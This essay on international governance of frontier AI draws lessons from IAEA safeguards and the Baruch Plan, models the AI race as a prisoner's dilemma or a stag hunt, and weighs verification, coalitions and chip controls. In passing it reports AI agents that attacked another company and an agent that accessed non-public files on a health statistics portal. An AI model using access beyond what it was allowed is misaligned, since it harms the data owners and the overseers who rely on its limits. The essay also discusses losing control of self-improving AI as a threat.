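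If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's director general, who informs its 35-member Board of Governors. The board can call on the country to correct the problem and report it to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions. The agency cannot use force. Its board reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

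Inspecting only declared sites can also miss secret work. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while the agency inspected its declared material. In 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that even this protocol depends on state consent.

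An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would differ most in which countries it had to inspect. The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't build them, while the five permanent members of the UN Security Council keep theirs. A limit on self-improving AI would have to restrain the United States and China, the leaders in AI, and a report that either had broken it would go to the Security Council, where both hold a veto.

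The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union may therefore be a better model for inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States stationed inspectors at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at an American one in Utah. Neither side needed a UN vote to respond to cheating.

### From the Baruch Plan to the safeguards of the 1970s

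In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take over the most dangerous nuclear activities, including the control of uranium. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works attribute the plan's failure to the emerging Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One concludes that the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949, saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

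The IAEA opened 11 years after Baruch's speech. According to Belfield, its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The NPT came into force in 1970. The following year, about 25 years after the speech, the agency's board approved the model for agreements covering all of a country's declared nuclear material. According to the work on the Baruch Plan that Hatz reviews, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

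China would probably see a limit that froze American laboratories' lead over Chinese ones the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The comparison is inexact, because the United States, the leading power in both cases, opposes international control in 2026.

IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* argues that governments can create institutions quickly when they concentrate on what a new body has to do. Its examples are the International Energy Agency, which was in place about a year after the 1973 oil embargo, and the Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up in 1989. But the governments behind these bodies had already agreed that there was a problem, and neither body had to inspect a superpower's most valuable technology.

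### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Inspectors can weigh 8 kilograms of plutonium and expect to find the same amount in ten years. They can also count AI chips, but the same chips can train a more capable model each year as algorithms improve. A thief can also copy a finished model without removing anything from the laboratory.

Inspectors can often distinguish civilian from military nuclear material by measuring it. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5 per cent of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons material usually contains about 90 per cent. Civilian and military AI are harder to distinguish, because a model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for an army, and a research agent can work on models for either one.

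Governments owned the important nuclear facilities in 1946, but private companies now own most frontier AI laboratories, so a government that signed a treaty would also have to make its companies obey it. Private ownership also has an advantage, because the companies already let outsiders test some of their models. Accascina (2026) argues in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that the UN could build on these tests, as the IAEA built up its presence inside nuclear sites.

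Speed is probably the most serious difference. If a laboratory produces a new AI model every six months, it would produce about 50 in 25 years, the time between the Baruch Plan and the model agreement for nuclear safeguards.

Belfield replies that frontier AI can be inspected because the largest training runs need enormous data centres. He also thinks the AI supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one, because many of its steps have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each type of item on the main nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59. He adds that an agency could start with harmless tasks, such as comparing test results, and audit data centres years later.

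His argument depends on progress continuing to come mainly from more computing power. He accepts that much better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken his case. Self-improving AI could produce those advances, so an agency designed around large data centres would be least useful if AI began to improve itself, which is what its supporters worry about most. The agency would still be worth having as long as large training runs remain necessary.

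### Two versions of the race

Suppose two governments each choose whether to wait for safety research or race ahead. The numbers in the table are invented, and higher is better.

| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races and the other waits | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

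In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 5 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both sides race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave to chase a hare. Here, racing alone has a payoff of only 2, because the winner might lose control of what it has built. Each side should now wait unless it expects its rival to race.

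*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. If ψ is 1 and both countries have a capability of 10, each has a security of 0. If one pauses and the other reaches 12, the security of the country that paused falls to −2. If both reach 12, each has a security of 0 again, but both have spent less effort on safety. The paper leaves loss of control out of the formula because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a later one.

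*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma because it would be so dangerous for everyone, including the winner. The two papers disagree mainly about what a government would gain by winning. A president faces a prisoner's dilemma if he believes his country would control the result, and a stag hunt if he doubts it. President Trump's description of AI in Shenzhen as "almost completely good", reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), suggests that he sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

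A government may think the danger is too small to make an agreement worthwhile. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop AI safely expect 59 points each. Two who always take risks expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the probability of losing everything at the end. Safe development is better for both only if *p* is above 9/68, or about 13 per cent. If both governments thought the danger was lower than that, even perfect inspections wouldn't make them want a limit. Other countries might still want one, since they could suffer from an accident without sharing the winner's gains.

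China may not be racing for superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only the American government appears to promote the idea of such a race, and that this could provoke China into joining. But Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* reports that both governments have rejected calls to slow AI development, so American officials have some reason to doubt that China would wait.

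### What verification changes

In the stag hunt, verification helps by building trust. With the numbers in the table, a government should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to wait. Suppose it initially puts that chance at 40 per cent, so it would race. Inspectors then report no violation. They never accuse an honest country, but they miss a cheat 30 per cent of the time. The chance that the rival is waiting rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 69 per cent, so the government should now wait. *The Manhattan Trap* also argues, more generally, that verification could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

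The same report wouldn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. A government that was 69 per cent sure its rival was waiting would expect about 3.8 from racing and 2.1 from waiting, and the surer it was, the greater the advantage of racing would be.

Verification has to make cheating less rewarding. Suppose the rival discovers the cheating with probability *d* and catches up, so that both sides get 1. A side that cheats then expects 5 × (1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*, which is less than the 3 it would get by waiting if *d* is above one half. With a 70 per cent chance of discovery, it expects only 2.2, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

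This works only if the rival makes the discovery early enough to catch up. Under the MIRI draft, countries update their chip registers at least every 90 days. A laboratory that produced a model every month could be three generations ahead before a false register was due for an update. Checks on a self-improvement loop would therefore need to be faster as well as more accurate.

Governments could also make losing the AI race less harmful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each government would value a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources more than a 20 per cent chance of having all of it. They would have to agree beforehand because the winner would have no reason to offer these terms afterwards. The winner would also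 have a reason to break the agreement, so it would need enforcement that still worked against a much stronger country.

### Can a company slow down on its own?

AI companies describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which they would like to slow down but rivals would overtake them. Bengio told the Security Council that "the race is not a law of nature" and that it results from the companies' own choices. He said the companies could slow down if they wanted to, though "we shouldn't count on it".

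Their behaviour in 2026 supports both parts of that remark. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August and paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. These decisions show that competition does not make every delay impossible.

But a short pause can be in a company's own interest even during a race. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and a further incident could have brought more lawsuits and stricter laws. Anthropic used its delay to fix security problems that might have been expensive later. A short pause for reasons like these is much easier than a year-long pause while a less scrupulous rival keeps going.

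The pauses were also narrower than a limit on self-improvement would be. Most of the chips freed by OpenAI's August restriction went to other work. Both companies decided for themselves when to stop, what to stop and what would count as ready to resume, and no outside body could have made either wait longer.

Competition still seems to affect how cautious AI companies are willing to be. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Dario Amodei promised the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. Two months later, the company adopted a waiting period for using new models in research that was much shorter than the one he recommended for the industry.

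Bengio is right that the companies have a choice, and the companies are probably right that they would lose more the longer a pause lasts. A common rule would protect companies that want to wait and constrain those that use their rivals as an excuse not to.

### What a coalition could do without the two powers

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Macron said accepting the principles of the Paris declaration should be a condition for access to markets, according to dpa-AFX. He said its supporters included 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The principles are too vague to enforce, but a coalition could turn some of them into specific conditions of sale.

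Such conditions could even apply to work inside a foreign laboratory. Another country's government can't order an American company to change how it does research, but it can refuse to let the company sell a model there unless it shows who controlled the tests during development. To sell its models in the coalition's countries, the invented laboratory would have to keep records and let an evaluator question the manager.

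The company could also decide not to sell in the coalition's countries, and hospitals and businesses there would then lose a tool that their foreign competitors still had. The threat would work only if the combined market was worth more to the company than the freedom to do research in secret, so a coalition that includes the EU has a much better chance than a group of small countries. The condition would have no effect on a laboratory that kept its best models for itself.

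The American government can cut off access too. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports. Countries that depend on American models would have to weigh the risk of a similar cutoff before threatening to block sales of those models.

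A coalition could also use chips as leverage. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. The Netherlands, which signed both the Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris declaration, could try something similar alone by restricting exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. But ASML depends on American components, including light sources made in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate. A Dutch restriction also wouldn't affect the chips laboratories already have.

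A stronger chip coalition would need Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korea and Japan, which supply memory and materials. South Korea and Japan were among the major AI countries that didn't sign the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch. Taiwan isn't a UN member, but it could still be inspected, as the IAEA already inspects its nuclear sites. All three rely on American military support, which would make them reluctant to use chips against American wishes.

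Shared evaluation is easier to start. Members could pool their experts, test every model sold to them, publish the results and compare incidents. Australia, another signatory of the call, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a health insurance statistics portal. A government review later found no access to sensitive personal data. With a common reporting system, other members could have checked their own websites for the same agent.

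This would give governments evidence that doesn't come from the developers, though it wouldn't limit self-improvement. They may need that evidence soon, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun work on their own standards body, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A coalition with its own evaluators could judge whether those standards are adequate, rather than mostly having to accept what the companies proposed.

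A coalition could also develop and test inspection methods in its members' own data centres, so that the United States and China could adopt them if they ever agreed to a limit. Until those two countries agree, the coalition's members can do little to enforce one.

### Would a world body concentrate power?

An agency that could stop any training run would have great power over the economy, and so would whoever controlled the agency. The MIRI draft would give most of that control to the United States and China, which already lead in AI.

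Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, proposes spreading the work of AI governance among many institutions. On the internet, one organisation develops technical standards and regional registries coordinate addresses, but no single authority runs the whole network. He wants AI expertise distributed in the same way, so that independent institutions can challenge companies and governments.

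A network like this would suit research, standards and evaluation. It would be less suited to enforcing a limit on self-improvement, because a laboratory that ignored the limit might gain a lead. Internet standards don't have this problem, since a computer that doesn't follow them can't communicate with the others. Somebody would therefore need the authority to stop the laboratory. That authority could be narrow, such as the power to inspect and report, and governments would decide any penalty.

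### Would it protect the leading companies?

Large companies can afford licences, compulsory insurance, lawyers and auditors more easily than new competitors can. The leading companies also have the most experts to offer when regulators write the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists this kind of capture by industry as a danger for any AI institution.

Belfield proposes regulating only the largest training runs. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the rules would affect perhaps five to ten very large companies, and complying would cost little compared with training. This protects a start-up that builds a medical chatbot, but is less helpful to a new frontier developer, since a regulator might distrust a company with no safety record and the established companies would already have their licences.

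Governments could require something less strict than a licence. According to Biometric Update, the legal scholar Federico Fusco wants developers of models with serious hacking abilities to notify a regulator confidentially, assess the risks and restrict access where necessary. This would cost a new company less than licensing, but the regulator would have less power to stop a dangerous project before it began.

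### Would poorer countries lose out?

Hatz notes that a "club" of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality, and that critics say the same of the nuclear system. Countries without nuclear weapons have long objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five powers keep theirs. A cap on training compute would draw the same complaint from poorer countries.

Supporters reply that an agency could give these countries things they can't get alone. Accascina points out that Britain and the United States test frontier models before release, and asks why the other 191 UN members shouldn't have the same assurance. Belfield would give an AI agency a dual mandate like the IAEA's, to promote both access to AI and safety. He mentions a French proposal for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

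More than 50 years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, the nuclear powers still haven't disarmed, so countries asked to give up training large models have reason to demand more than promises. They could insist on a schedule under which each new restriction takes effect only after the leading AI countries have provided the agreed access, computing power or training for local evaluators. They would also need votes in the body that decides whether the leading countries have done so.
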